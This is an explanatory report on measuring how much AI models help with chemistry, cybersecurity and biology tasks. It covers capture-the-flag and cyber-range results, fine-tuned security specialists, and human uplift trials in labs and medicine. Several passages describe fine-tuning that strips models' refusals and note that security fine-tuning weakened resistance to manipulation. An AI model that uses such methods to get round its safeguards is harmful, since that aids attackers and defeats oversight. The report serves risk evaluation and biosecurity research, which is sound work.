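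*RxnOptBench* (2026) tests whether models can choose the best conditions for ordinary chemical reactions, using results from published tables as the answer key. In the multiple-choice version where all the conditions vary together, ChemLLM, a chemistry specialist, picked the best option 20.7% of the time, compared with 36.8% for Claude Opus 4.7, a general model. On a second measure, which gives credit for good but suboptimal choices, ChemLLM scored 0.545 and random guessing scored 0.540. *RxnOptBench* found no measurable overall advantage from chemistry training. However, Claude is far more capable than any small specialist, so this comparison is weaker evidence of the effect of fine-tuning than a comparison between a specialist and the model it was fine-tuned from.

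Fine-tuning has worked better elsewhere. *Evaluating the Progression of Large Language Model Capabilities for Small-Molecule Drug Design* (2026) describes further training of a 30-billion-parameter open model on drug design tasks. The model improved significantly on many of them, but not noticeably on the harder ones. The paper suggests that the model would need more basic training in the field before reinforcement learning could help with those. If so, S was too low for practice at those tasks to work, which is a reason to expect more from specialist models that receive both kinds of training.

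*Eliciting Harmful Capabilities by Fine-Tuning On Safeguarded Outputs*, a study from January 2026, found that fine-tuned open models improved on graded long-form chemistry tasks. These tasks are closer to the hazard and demand more than multiple-choice questions do, so fine-tuning can evidently improve more than quiz scores. However, better grades on these tasks don't show that a person could carry out the work.

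## Cybersecurity: from questions to solved challenges

Cybersecurity allows a cleaner comparison of knowledge and practical success than biology or chemistry does. A security model can carry out a task itself by running commands on a computer, while a biology model can only advise the person doing the laboratory work. The target is a machine built for the test, so an evaluator can see within hours whether the model succeeded, without recruiting volunteers or putting anyone at risk.

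### Challenges and ranges

Security students and professionals practise in capture-the-flag competitions. The organisers build a small system with a deliberate weakness and hide a short piece of text, called the flag, inside it. Contestants can reach the flag only by finding and using the weakness. The challenges cover subjects such as cryptography, web applications and digital forensics, at levels from high school to professional. Several of the biology tests relied on other models to grade written answers, but marking these challenges needs no judgement. In Reflection's tests, for example, a model must submit the exact flag to solve a challenge, and there is no partial credit.

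A cyber range is an emulated network used to test models on longer tasks. The model has to explore the network and complete a chain of steps to reach its goal, so errors can compound. OpenAI used five ranges in its gpt-oss study and rated four easy and one medium. It had no human results for comparison, but expected a security professional to solve all five.

Both kinds of test are simpler than a real attack, because a weakness is certain to exist and nobody is defending the system. Contestants also often post solutions to published challenges online, where a model can look them up or may have read them in training. OpenAI blocked websites that contained solutions, and Reflection used challenges that were never public. OpenAI treats a poor result as a strong sign that a model lacks skills it would need to attack on its own, but does not treat a good result as proof of high capability.

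### Small specialists and security quizzes

*CyberLLMInstruct* (ElZemity, Arief and Li, 2025) collected 54,928 pairs of instructions and replies about security and fine-tuned seven open models on them. Six of the models had fewer than ten billion parameters. The paper measured how fine-tuning changed the models' percentage scores on CyberMetric, a quiz with 10,000 questions.

| Model | Before fine-tuning | After fine-tuning |
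|---|---|---|
| Phi 3 Mini 3.8B | 4.8 | 19.2 |
| Mistral 7B | 74.8 | 88.9 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 54.1 | 66.1 |
| Llama 3 8B | 36.0 | 50.8 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 71.3 | 88.5 |
| Gemma 2 9B | 43.3 | 59.8 |
| Llama 2 70B | 66.1 | 74.8 |

All seven models improved, by 14 points on average. However, Phi 3 Mini started far below the score expected from guessing, so it must usually have failed to give an answer the marking software could read. ElZemity and colleagues had to improve that software and add other models as judges before they could extract answers reliably. If fine-tuning taught some models to state their answers more clearly, part of their gain is unrelated to security.

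The gain for Llama 3.1 8B also depends on who measured the starting point. On a 2,000-question version of CyberMetric, ElZemity and colleagues recorded a rise from 73% to 91%. *Llama-3.1-FoundationAI-SecurityLLM-Reasoning-8B Technical Report* (Yang, Li and colleagues, 2026) reports a score of 85% without any security training for the version that Meta had trained to follow instructions. From that starting point, the gain would be 6 points instead of 18. The two teams used different prompts and marking methods, and may have used different versions of the model.

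Yang and colleagues describe Foundation-Sec-8B-Reasoning, a cybersecurity model that Cisco built from Llama 3.1 8B. Cisco trained it first on eight billion tokens of security text, then on about two million worked examples, more than a quarter of them about security, and finally with reinforcement learning. The table compares its scores, in percent, with those of the instruction-following version of Llama 3.1 8B and of Qwen3-8B, a newer general model of the same size.

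| Test | Llama 3.1 8B | Foundation-Sec | Qwen3-8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Extracting attack techniques from descriptions | 13.2 | 49.1 | 40.8 |
| Matching new flaws to a standard list of weaknesses | 47.3 | 70.4 | 46.4 |
| Matching older flaws to the same list | 53.1 | 75.3 | 54.2 |
| Quiz on threat intelligence | 60.7 | 69.1 | 64.9 |
| SecEval (general quiz) | 83.2 | 84.8 | 88.6 |
| MMLU security questions (general quiz) | 76.8 | 78.2 | 84.6 |
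| CyberMetric (general quiz) | 85.1 | 84.3 | 90.3 |
| SecBench (general quiz) | 74.9 | 72.5 | 83.5 |

The specialist improved greatly at sorting and labelling security information. It scored slightly higher than GPT-5, a far more capable closed model, at matching new flaws to the list (70.4% against 70.1%). On the four general quizzes it scored about the same as the original Llama, and Qwen3-8B, which had no specialist training, scored higher on all four. Extensive security training therefore does not necessarily raise a general security quiz score, and a developer who reported only CyberMetric would have missed the improvement in sorting and labelling.

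Neither team tested its specialists on challenges or ranges. ElZemity and colleagues' other experiment tested how well the models resisted manipulation, and the fine-tuned versions did worse in every category. Yang and colleagues added ten general tests, including one on writing short programs, where the specialist scored 80% and Llama 82%. The specialist therefore seems to have kept most of its general ability. But the reinforcement learning rewarded correct answers to questions, and the published results don't show whether the model can work through a security problem at a terminal.

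### The same knowledge with and without options

The CTFKnow quiz measures how much models depend on seeing the possible answers. In *Measuring and Augmenting Large Language Models for Solving Capture-the-Flag Challenges*, Ji, Wu and colleagues (2025) used GPT-4 to extract technical knowledge from 1,084 published solutions. They made one multiple-choice question and one open question for each of 1,996 pieces of knowledge, for a total of 3,992. The open question has almost the same wording but no options. Another model marked the open answers and accepted one only if it would work as well as the reference answer without changes.

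| | With options | Without options | Drop (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 87.8% | 50.7% | 37.1 |
| Llama 3 70B | 86.5% | 36.8% | 49.7 |
| GPT-4 Turbo | 85.9% | 51.9% | 34.0 |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 79.2% | 35.4% | 43.8 |
| Mixtral 8x7B | 79.2% | 30.4% | 48.8 |
| Five students (sample of questions) | 63.3% | 32.7% | 30.7 |

Neither lucky guesses nor the choice of grader explains much of the drop. Correcting for guesses lowers GPT-4o's first score only to about 84%, and GPT-4 Turbo's answers scored 51.9% when it graded them itself and 55.3% when another company's model did. Strict marking may explain more, because partly right answers counted as wrong.

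Llama 3 70B and GPT-4 Turbo scored almost the same on the multiple-choice questions, but GPT-4 Turbo led by 15 points when the options were removed. Someone choosing between them by multiple-choice score would have picked the open-weight Llama, although it was much less able to produce the answers itself. Open questions were also harder when they came from harder challenges, with GPT-4o correctly answering nearly 80% of those based on the easiest challenges and about 45% of those based on the hardest.

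Solving challenges was harder still. Ji and colleagues cite earlier studies in which models solved no more than 30% of challenges, even simple ones. The comparison is loose because the questions and challenges came from separate collections, but records of failed attempts help explain the gap. Models often lacked software they needed and could not install it, or wrote a complete program and then failed to debug it. In some of these attempts, the model had already identified the right approach.

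Ji and colleagues then built CTFAgent, which looks up relevant knowledge while the model works and gives it better tools. Without retraining, the model solved 73 of 100 high-school challenges, up from 39, and more than doubled its total on a harder university set. CTFAgent supplied knowledge and tools together, so these totals don't show which helped more. All five models in the study were general-purpose ones from 2023 and 2024, and the smallest was several times the size of a typical specialist model.

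### Practising on challenges: gpt-oss

For the cybersecurity half of its 2025 study, OpenAI used reinforcement learning to train a copy of gpt-oss-120b on 264 challenges at high-school, university and unclassified level. The model had a terminal, standard security software and a web browser. OpenAI kept the professional challenges for the final test.

The original gpt-oss-120b already did well on security quiz questions, scoring 92.6% on CyberMetric when Yang and colleagues tested the released model. The copy fine-tuned for security did slightly better than the original on professional challenges, but the difference was within the margin of error, and both scored below o3. On the ranges, every model scored 0% unless OpenAI gave it hints. A model could therefore score above 90% on a security quiz and still fail every range without hints, including the four that OpenAI considered easy.

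The biology copy had gained mainly from complying with requests and from browsing, and neither helped much in cybersecurity. The original gpt-oss never refused a task in the security tests, so there were no refusals to remove. The cybersecurity copy did not try to browse 74% of the time, and browsing produced information that helped it make progress only 4% of the time.

Most of the failures OpenAI observed came from weak general ability. The model misjudged time limits, waited on slow commands, struggled to use its tools and underused the hints. It also abandoned promising approaches early, or gave up and guessed. More facts about security would not have prevented most of these mistakes. OpenAI had already trained gpt-oss extensively to act as an agent, and was not surprised that practice on security problems added little.

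OpenAI also tried training the model on successful solutions from a stronger internal model, and having it choose the best of several possible next actions. None of these methods improved results by more than four percentage points. Repeated attempts helped, but slowly. OpenAI estimated that the model would need 367 tries per challenge to solve 75% of the professional set. A well-funded group might accept that many attempts when working offline, but on a live system they would be likely to attract attention.

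### Learning from solution attempts: Cyber-Zero

Smaller models gained much more from practice in another experiment. In *Cyber-Zero*, Zhuo, Wang and colleagues (2025) used a large open model, DeepSeek-V3, to turn 6,188 published solutions into simulated step-by-step attempts, including mistakes and changes of plan. They fine-tuned smaller models on 9,464 of these attempts, leaving out solutions from the competitions used in the tests. Each model then had one try at each of 323 challenges. The table gives the number solved before and after fine-tuning, and the overall share.

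| Model | High school (91) | University (192) | Professional (40) | All 323 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 38 → 59 | 3 → 12 | 2 → 4 | 13% → 23% |
| Qwen3-14B | 55 → 67 | 5 → 19 | 5 → 8 | 20% → 29% |
| Qwen3-32B | 60 → 75 | 9 → 26 | 2 → 7 | 22% → 33% |

The fine-tuned 8B model solved 75 challenges, slightly more than the 71 solved by the original 32B model, which is four times as large. Fine-tuning can evidently make up for much of a difference in size. But larger fine-tuned models still tended to solve more challenges, and size affected which challenges fine-tuning helped with. After fine-tuning, the 8B model solved 32 additional challenges, 21 of them at high-school level. The 32B model solved 37 additional challenges, 22 of them at university or professional level, but still failed two thirds of the whole set.

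Two of these models also appear in Yang and colleagues' quiz results, which allows a rare comparison of quiz and challenge scores for models the size of a typical specialist. Before any security training, Qwen3-8B scored 90.3% on CyberMetric and solved 13% of the challenges, while Qwen3-14B scored 91.0% and solved 20%. The gap was less than one percentage point on the quiz but almost seven on the challenges. The two teams ran the models with different settings, so the exact figures deserve little weight, but models that score about 90% on CyberMetric can clearly differ a good deal in how many challenges they solve.

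Part of the improvement may come from familiarity with the test software. Zhuo and colleagues wrote the practice attempts in the format of an agent program called EnIGMA and used an improved version of it for the tests. The effect would resemble the gain from practising multiple-choice questions, but it is more useful because anyone who ran the model in that program would benefit.

Results from two coding agents suggest how large such effects can be. These models, with 7 and 32 billion parameters, had been trained intensively on software repair. The smaller one solved no security challenges, and the team found that it had largely stopped following instructions outside its own field. After security practice it solved 16.7%, almost the same as a general Qwen2.5 model of its size after the same practice (16.8%). Most of its apparent gain was probably a recovery of ordinary abilities. Before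 security practice, the larger agent solved 12.7%, compared with 23.2% for a general Qwen2.5 model. Practice at software repair did not transfer to security challenges, even though both involve reading code and typing commands.

A shortage of practice challenges may partly explain why gpt-oss gained so little. OpenAI used 264 challenges, whereas the solutions in *Cyber-Zero* covered 4,610. When Zhuo and colleagues trained Qwen3-14B on only a tenth of theirs, still more than OpenAI had, it solved 58% of the high-school set, slightly less than before fine-tuning and far below the 74% it reached with the full collection. Before fine-tuning, gpt-oss had also already had much of the general agent training that the smaller models seem to have lacked. The two studies also used different training methods, so comparing them cannot show how much each factor contributed.

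### Facts for quizzes, practice for tasks

Together, these experiments suggest that training on facts raises quiz scores and practice raises task scores. The table shows what each team measured.

| Training | Model size | Security quizzes | Challenges |
|---|---|---|---|
| Instructions and replies (*CyberLLMInstruct*) | 3.8 to 70 billion | Up 14 points on average | Not tested |
| Texts, worked examples and rewarded answers (Foundation-Sec) | 8 billion | Large gains on some tests, none on others | Not tested |
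| Solution attempts (*Cyber-Zero*, Qwen3 models) | 8 to 32 billion | Not tested | Up 9 to 11 points |
| Rewarded attempts (gpt-oss) | 120 billion | Not tested | Little change |

Each team tested only the outcome that its training was meant to improve. *Cyber-Zero* supports the second half of the hypothesis, at least for models with little prior practice. The first half is weaker than it looks, because nobody gave the models trained on facts any challenges to solve, and they might have improved at those too. Practice attempts also contain facts, so a model trained on thousands of solutions learns what kinds of weakness exist as well as how to keep working on a problem.

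*The Digital Cybersecurity Expert* (Wang, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) offers indirect evidence from a larger quiz, with 11,050 multiple-choice questions sorted into facts, concepts and procedures. The procedure questions cover practical matters such as how to use a particular tool. A model got credit for a question only if it answered correctly with the right option in each of the four positions. Llama 3.1 8B scored 86% on facts and 62% on procedures, the 70B version 92% and 75%, and GPT-4o 95% and 82%. Models seem to learn facts more thoroughly than procedures from general training on text, even when a question about a procedure only requires the model to recognise the right answer.

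The Llama results don't show whether a small specialist is at a greater disadvantage in practical knowledge than in factual knowledge. The 70B model scored 13 points higher than the 8B model on procedures and 6 points higher on facts, but the 8B model had less room to improve on facts because it made fewer errors there. Relative to the 8B model, the 70B model made 46% fewer errors on facts and 34% fewer on procedures.

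Wang and colleagues also found that facts can matter a good deal for applied work. They identified what each model did not know, supplied the missing knowledge, and retested the model on three existing sets of security tasks. In the best case, this corrected 84% of the model's earlier wrong answers. CTFAgent's ability to look things up may have helped in the same way. Supplying facts seems to raise task scores when the model fails for lack of a fact, but to do little when it loses track of time or cannot operate its tools.

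A direct test would train one copy of a small model on published solutions as plain text and another copy on practice attempts based on the same solutions, then evaluate both on a quiz and a set of challenges. Neither *Cyber-Zero* nor the quiz studies included that comparison.

### Open models in late 2026

The gpt-oss and *Cyber-Zero* experiments are more than a year old, and open models have advanced a great deal since. The four-to-seven-month lag that the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) reported in July 2026 is for GLM-5.2, the most capable open-weight model it tested. GLM-5.2 was four months behind on tasks that each test a specific skill, where it performed about as well as Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, and seven months behind on cyber ranges, where it matched the older Claude Opus 4.5.

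The longer lag on ranges is consistent with open models being weaker at sustained work than at separate skills. It is also the less certain of the two figures. *Who Does Withholding Delay?* (2026) notes that AISI tested the models on only a handful of ranges and considers that evidence weaker than the results from its 70 narrow tasks. The paper also cites AISI's estimates that, at advertised prices, one very long range run would cost about $85 with Claude Opus, $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro, another open model. Low prices make repeated attempts more practical, although actual costs may differ.

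In a second assessment that month, AISI and its US counterpart tested Kimi K3. According to *Sovereign by necessity?* (2026), the model scored 32% on ExploitBench, which requires working exploits for 41 recent flaws in V8, the software that runs JavaScript in Chrome. The best earlier open-weight model had scored 24%, and the leading closed models were still well ahead. Because these flaws come from real software, the test is considerably closer to an actual attack than a student competition is.

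Reflection tested Beam and other open models on 50 private challenges, allowing up to 1,000 commands for each. In its November 2026 results, success fell quickly as the challenges got harder.

| Difficulty | Challenges | Typical result for an open model |
|---|---|---|
| Easy | 14 | All or nearly all solved |
| Medium | 21 | Half to two thirds solved |
| Hard | 14 | One to six solved |
| Expert | 1 | Solved by one model only |

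The two best models solved 31 of the 50 challenges and the weakest solved 6. Most of the ten challenges that required a long sequence of stages remained unsolved. Beam solved only 9 of the 14 easy challenges, fewer than most of the other models, but it solved the second-highest number of hard ones, so a test with only easy challenges would have underestimated it. Reflection used its own general agent program, which it had not adapted for security, and expects a better one would raise Beam's scores.

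Other evidence supports that expectation. *The Disruptive Impact of Large Language Models on Capture the Flag Competitions* (2026) reviewed published tests and found that adding agent software to a model consistently made more difference than moving to the next generation of model. Limits on run length also matter. *Unconstrained CTI-REALM with Open-Weights* (2026) compared 19 open and 7 closed models on a defensive task, writing rules that detect attacks. Some open models had been running out of turns under the standard limit. With the limit relaxed, open models achieved the two highest scores.

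*AgentCyberRange* (2026) reports that leading AI systems completed a substantial minority of the tasks in its ranges, which are realistic test networks, and also found weaknesses that the designers had not planted. These ranges differ from OpenAI's, so the results do not form a single trend with the zero scores from 2025, but those scores no longer represent the limit of what AI can do.

The open models behind the best-documented recent results are also very large. Beam has about 60 times as many parameters as Foundation-Sec-8B, and Kimi K3, with 2.8 trillion, has 350 times as many. The evidence on small specialist models is older and more limited, and for challenges it comes mainly from *Cyber-Zero*. Developers could fill this gap without a laboratory or a long trial. Zhuo and colleagues' software can test a model on more than 300 challenges in under five hours, so a developer who releases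 a specialist security model could easily report challenge results for it and for the model it came from.

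## Trials of people working with a model

Measuring a biology model's uplift means comparing people with and without the model, because a person has to do the laboratory work. Two studies from February 2026 did this with the same generation of leading general models, and their results seem to conflict. In one, beginners in a laboratory were no more likely to complete the main sequence of tasks with models than without them, while in the other, beginners working at a computer were more than three times as accurate with models.

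### Eight weeks in a laboratory

Active Site, a nonprofit that measures what AI can do in biology, ran the laboratory trial in the summer of 2025. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports the results. The 153 participants were mostly undergraduates, and none had more than two weeks of hands-on experience with the main techniques. Active Site randomly assigned 77 of them to work with the internet and AI models, and the other 76 to work with the internet alone. Each person could attend 39 four-hour sessions, or about four weeks of full-time work.

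The models came from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, and included OpenAI's o3. They ran without safety classifiers, the programs that block hazardous requests. All participants had four hours of training in using language models before the assignment, so that neither group started with an advantage.

Three core tasks (cell culture, molecular cloning and virus production) represented the main stages of making a virus from its genetic sequence. The team used low-risk materials, including a virus that cannot reproduce by itself. Participants had a fully equipped laboratory but no protocols or teachers, and had to work out which materials and methods to use. They could attempt each task as often as they liked. Staff checked whether each sample met the criteria for success without knowing which group it came from.

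Four of the 77 people with models (5.2%) and five of the 76 without them (6.6%) completed all three core tasks. The 95% confidence interval for the difference runs from 10 percentage points in favour of the internet group to 7 points in favour of the group with models. Active Site's plain summary of the trial, *Does frontier AI enhance novices in molecular biology?*, gives the success rate for each task.

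| Task | Internet only | Internet and models | Difference (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Micropipetting (warm-up) | 78% | 82% | +4 |
| Cell culture (core) | 55% | 69% | +14 |
| Molecular cloning (core) | 18% | 16% | −3 |
| Virus production (core) | 12% | 18% | +6 |
| RNA quantification | 7% | 10% | +4 |

Cell culture is the only task with much sign of a benefit. The success rate was 68.8% with models and 55.3% without, a difference just short of statistical significance (P = 0.059). People with models also succeeded about six days earlier, which was a significant difference. Among the 128 people who attended nearly every session, the gap in success rates was wider, at 79.7% against 62.5%, and was also significant. But this comparison excludes people who dropped out after random assignment, so the two groups may no longer be alike. Hong and colleagues also tested several tasks without adjusting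 for the number of comparisons, which makes a significant result more likely to arise by chance.

People with models did get further into the tasks. The team divided the four main tasks into 22 steps, and a larger share of the group with models reached each step except the last one in molecular cloning. (The summary counts 16 of 17 steps instead of 21 of 22.) This is weaker evidence than 21 separate results would be, because the same people go through the steps in order, so a few more people starting a task can raise the count at every later step. In a statistical model that allows for the sequence, the probability that access to AI models helped people progress was between 81% and 96%, depending on the task.

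### What the trial could detect

The trial was too small to measure the effect on the core sequence well. The team had assumed that 18.8% of people would succeed without models and 40.4% with them, a gap that about 75 people in each group would have been enough to detect. But the tasks were much harder than the team assumed, and only 6.6% of the internet group succeeded. At that rate, the trial had a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success, to a success rate of about 12%, and a 73% chance of detecting a tripling, to about 17%.

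Hong and colleagues therefore combined the results of all five tasks after the trial, using a statistical model that accounts for differences in participants' skill. They estimate that access to AI models multiplies the chance of success at a typical task of this kind by 1.4 (95% credible interval 0.74 to 2.62). For the core sequence, the estimate is 1.32 (0.69 to 2.35). The internet group's success rate on that sequence was 6.6%, so a ratio of 1.32 would mean about two more successes for every 100 people who try, and the top of the interval would mean about nine more.

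The team chose this analysis after seeing how few people had succeeded, and it assumes the tasks are similar enough that results on one can help estimate results on the others. It is still the best single summary of the trial. There is probably a modest benefit, smaller than most experts expected.

Parry, Williams and colleagues, in *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, recorded those expectations before the results were known. They surveyed 30 biosecurity experts, 17 virologists and 30 superforecasters (people with a record of accurate forecasting). The figures below are median forecasts of the share of participants who would complete the core tasks.

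| | Internet only | Internet and models |
|---|---|---|
| All 77 forecasters | 12% | 27% |
| Superforecasters | 8% | 16% |
| Virologists | 30% | 40% |
| Actual result | 6.6% | 5.2% |

Benchmark scores probably contributed to the overestimate. An essay by a member of the trial team notes that in early 2025, o3 outscored 94% of virology experts on troubleshooting questions in their own specialties (METR, 2026). Many people reasonably assumed that such a model would greatly help a beginner in a laboratory.

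The same essay warns against treating the trial as conclusive. A trial measures both what the model can do and how well people use it, and many participants may have been slow to learn. For instance, two in five people with models never uploaded an image, although the models could examine photographs of an experiment. But the results do not show that using the models more would have helped, since neither the amount of text people exchanged with them nor the number of images they uploaded predicted success at cell culture.

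### Higher scores at a computer

Zhang, Knight and colleagues (2026) ran the other study, *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, for SecureBio and Scale AI, which supplies data and evaluations for AI. Their participants had little or no experience of complex biological experiments and worked entirely at a computer. Ten people without a scientific education answered questions over two months, alternating between tasks with and without models. Another 47, with technical backgrounds and some programming experience, did longer coding and design tasks, and most did only one. Participants had up to 13 hours for some tasks. The models included o3, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Opus 4, which people in the laboratory trial could also use.

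After adjustment for differences between people and questions, accuracy rose from about 5% without models to more than 17% with them. The paper describes people with models as 4.16 times more accurate, but that is the ratio of the odds (successes per failure). The ratio of the accuracy rates is about 3.4.

The table gives average scores in percent for some of the tests. The first three tests are from SecureBio and require a model or person to select every true statement. Two of the four figures for models alone are averages over several models, and the other two are for the best model.

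| Test | Internet only | With models | Models alone | Experts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HPCT (human pathogens) | 10.4 | 41.3 | 41.1 (average) | 31.0 |
| VCT (virology) | 5.1 | 27.7 | – | 22.2 |
| MBCT (molecular biology) | – | 25.3 | 49.2 (best) | 32.5 |
| LAB-Bench (laboratory research) | – | 42.2 | 60.5 (best) | – |
| Humanity's Last Exam (hard general questions) | – | 27.8 | 10.7 (average) | – |
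| Fragment design (coding) | 16.7 | 77.8 | – | – |
| Long-form virology | 58.2 | 53.4 | – | – |

On several tests, people would have scored higher by submitting the best model's answer unchanged. On MBCT, they scored about half as much as that model did alone. Zhang and colleagues found that people who deferred more to the models tended to score higher. About half the participants expressed uncertainty when comparing different models' answers, and a beginner has little basis for choosing between two confident answers about molecular biology.

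On Humanity's Last Exam, people working with a model beat even the best model alone, which scored 21.1%. This suggests that they contributed something themselves, but the team stopped collecting data on this exam early because a few participants had found its questions online. The long-form virology test is the only one where models did not help. The team had given everyone the scientific paper the task was based on, so people without models already had the most useful source.

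The study has weaknesses that could have affected the size of the effect. Only ten people took the question tests, and the team alternated their conditions in a fixed order instead of randomizing them. Some participants had experience evaluating language models, so they may have used them better than most beginners would. Still, the fourfold and fivefold differences on HPCT and VCT are too large for these problems to explain, and the models clearly helped people answer questions.

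### How both results can hold

In a task done at a computer, the model's answer can be the finished product, so someone who copies a correct list of statements gets full marks without understanding any of them. In the laboratory trial, participants who had an answer still had to recognise it as correct, find the materials, carry out the procedure and notice if it had gone wrong, and then do the same for the next stage.

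The loss from one stage to the next follows the same arithmetic as the twelve-step brewing example, where a large gain on three steps barely changed the chance of finishing. The trial's stages were not independent, though, because only people who had kept cells alive could attempt virus production. If success at virus production and at cloning had been unrelated, only about 3% of people with models and 2% of people without them would have managed both. The actual rates for the whole sequence were higher, so the successes were concentrated among a few capable people, who might have done well even without a model.

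Some of the contrast also comes from comparing ratios. Accuracy at the computer rose by about 12 percentage points and success at cell culture by about 14, but the first is a ratio of 3.4 and the second a ratio of 1.25. More than half of the internet group succeeded at cell culture without a model, so the ratio could not have exceeded 1.8 even if everyone with a model had succeeded. SecureBio's tests are marked so strictly that people without models score close to zero, which makes very large ratios possible.

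Ordinary sources also seem more useful, relative to a model, in practical work than on written questions. Both groups in the laboratory named YouTube as their most helpful resource, ahead of any single model. A video can show someone how to handle cells properly, but it is nearly useless for deciding which of eight statements is true.

The computer study is good evidence about tasks where a person or model answers questions and designs things on a screen, and the laboratory trial is good evidence about work in a physical laboratory, so neither can substitute for the other. Zhang and colleagues themselves call the effect in a physical laboratory an open question.

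### Wrong choices before the laboratory work

A natural explanation for why the trial showed so little effect was that the models gave good advice but beginners lacked the manual skill to follow it. The molecular cloning task seemed to support this. Participants had to choose DNA parts from a supplied collection, choose a method for joining them, and then do the work by hand. By the trial's original count, 60 of the 77 people with models requested materials and 56 of those requested the right ones, but only 12 completed the task, so most of the failures appeared to happen during the lab work.

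*Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?* (Rodriguez, Mak and Admans, 2026) shows that this reading was largely wrong. Researchers from SecureBio and RAND went through the participants' laboratory notebooks and their conversations with the models. Many people had requested several parts, only some of which were right, and then used the wrong ones. The researchers therefore classified each person by what they had used in their last attempt.

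| Outcome for the 60 people who requested materials | Original count | Reanalysis |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong parts | 4 | 27 |
| Right parts, wrong method | Not separated | 4 |
| Right choices, failed in the laboratory | 44 | 17 |
| Succeeded | 12 | 12 |

Of the 33 people who used the right parts, 29 also used the right method. Of the 48 who requested materials and failed, 31 had made a choice that ruled out success before they started the practical work. Among people whose choices could have worked, 12 out of 29 (41%) succeeded, compared with the 12 out of 56 (21%) implied by the original count.

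Choosing the parts and the method needs no manual skill, so a model should be able to do it, but in the transcripts the mid-2025 models often gave wrong advice about it. Hong and colleagues had noticed that people with models first requested materials sooner than people without them, but were no quicker to request the correct ones.

The 41% is an upper estimate of how well beginners can do the practical part, because the people who chose correctly may also have been more careful, and some of the other 31 would have failed at the bench anyway. The 31 wrong choices cannot all be attributed to the models, because a participant may have left out information the model needed or ignored a correct answer. The figures also cover only people with models. People using the internet alone faced the same choices, and slightly more of them completed the task. The reanalysis therefore explains why models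 failed to help with cloning, but gives no reason to think that they made people worse at it.

If better advice had led all 60 people to the right choices and 41% of them had then succeeded, roughly 25 of the 77 people with models (32%) would have completed the cloning task, compared with 18% in the internet group. The effect on the whole sequence would have been smaller, because only 14 people with models succeeded at virus production. Even perfect advice about cloning could not have raised completion of the core tasks above 18% unless it had also helped with virus production.

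Rodriguez and colleagues report that models from 2026 no longer make several of the mistakes that mattered most and cope much better with poorly written prompts, the kind a beginner is likely to write. They infer that a new trial could find more uplift. That is plausible, though the evidence comes from testing models and not from watching people use them. After learning the trial's result, the forecasters surveyed by Parry and colleagues gave a median forecast of 7% for the group with models if someone repeated the trial in 2026. This forecast may be too low, since they had not seen the reanalysis.

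### The dispute over tacit knowledge

The reanalysis is relevant to an older dispute about tacit knowledge, the hard-to-describe skill that comes with practice, such as a brewer's ability to tell from the smell that a batch has gone wrong. If beginners fail because they lack this skill, a model trained on textbooks will help them little, even after fine-tuning on more of them.

Jia, Chandler Bostock and Mak (2026) argue in *The Myth of the “Tacit Knowledge” Barrier* that people rely too much on tacit knowledge as a barrier. The term covers skills that take vastly different amounts of time to learn. The article estimates the time for each, drawing on its SecureBio authors' combined laboratory experience of about 60 years.

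| Skill | Estimated time to learn |
|---|---|
| Basic manual techniques | Days with supervision, weeks without |
| Running a protocol in order and on time | Weeks to months |
| Recognising common failures | Weeks to months |
| Adapting a protocol to local conditions | Months to years |
| Diagnosing failures that nobody has documented | Years |

Jia and colleagues accept that the skills in the last row are a real barrier, but they argue that the simplest kinds of biological misuse need only basic skills. They consider those skills common, citing the 131,500 degrees in biological and biomedical sciences that the United States awarded in 2022 and the 7,500 students who enter an international engineering biology competition each year. But most of these people presumably had teachers and working laboratories, so the figures are evidence that people can learn the skills, not of how many could learn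 them alone.

The opposing view is that specialised work depends on practical know-how that written instructions leave out. Some of this knowledge belongs to groups more than to individuals, because colleagues develop a way of working together and correct one another's mistakes. Participants in the laboratory trial worked alone and could not message or email anyone, so a group with one experienced member might do considerably better.

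The trial produced evidence for both sides. More than half of the internet group succeeded at cell culture, which Hong and colleagues had expected to be hard without a mentor because it depends on sterile technique and on judging by eye whether cells are healthy. About four in five participants mastered micropipetting. These results fit the claim that people can teach themselves basic techniques in weeks. But 17 of the 29 people who had the right parts and method still failed at cloning, and few people in either group managed virus production. The organisers also made the work easier by supplying the laboratory, equipment and materials.

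Professional experience does not seem to make the difficulty of laboratory work obvious. The virologists in the forecasting survey know this work best, yet they were the most optimistic about beginners, expecting 30% to complete the core tasks with only the internet. Perhaps people who have used a technique for years forget how many ways there are to get it wrong.

On this evidence, the need for tacit knowledge makes it hard to finish a long sequence of laboratory tasks but is only a weak obstacle to learning any single basic technique. Eight weeks is too short to show how much of this difficulty is permanent. Jia and colleagues estimate that learning to run a protocol and recognise common failures takes weeks to months, so eight weeks may have been enough for only some participants, and a longer trial might have had a higher completion rate.

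### A parallel from medicine

A much larger study in medicine shows that people can fail to benefit from a model's knowledge even when the task requires no manual skill. In *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public*, Bean, Payne and colleagues (2026) gave 1,298 people in the UK descriptions of medical problems they might have at home. Participants had to name conditions that could explain the symptoms and choose what to do, from staying at home to calling an ambulance. They were randomly assigned to use one of three general-purpose models from 2024 (GPT-4o, Llama 3 or Command R+) or whatever they would normally use, which for most was a search engine or their own knowledge.

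| | Named a relevant condition | Chose the right action |
|---|---|---|
| Models alone, given the full description | 94.9% | 56.3% |
| People using the models | Under 34.5% | Under 44.2% |

People using models did no better than the control group at choosing what to do, and they did worse at naming a relevant condition. The control group's odds of naming one were 1.76 times as high. Llama 3, an open-weight model, scored highest of the three models when working alone, at 99.2%, but its users did no better than users of the other two.

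In the transcripts, a relevant condition came up in only 66% to 73% of conversations, depending on the model, compared with about 95% when the models had the full description. People often left out symptoms, and 16 of 30 sampled conversations began with a message that gave only part of the necessary information. People also failed to use much of what the models told them. The models suggested an average of 2.2 conditions per conversation, about a third of them correct, and the lists people handed in were hardly more accurate than the models' suggestions.

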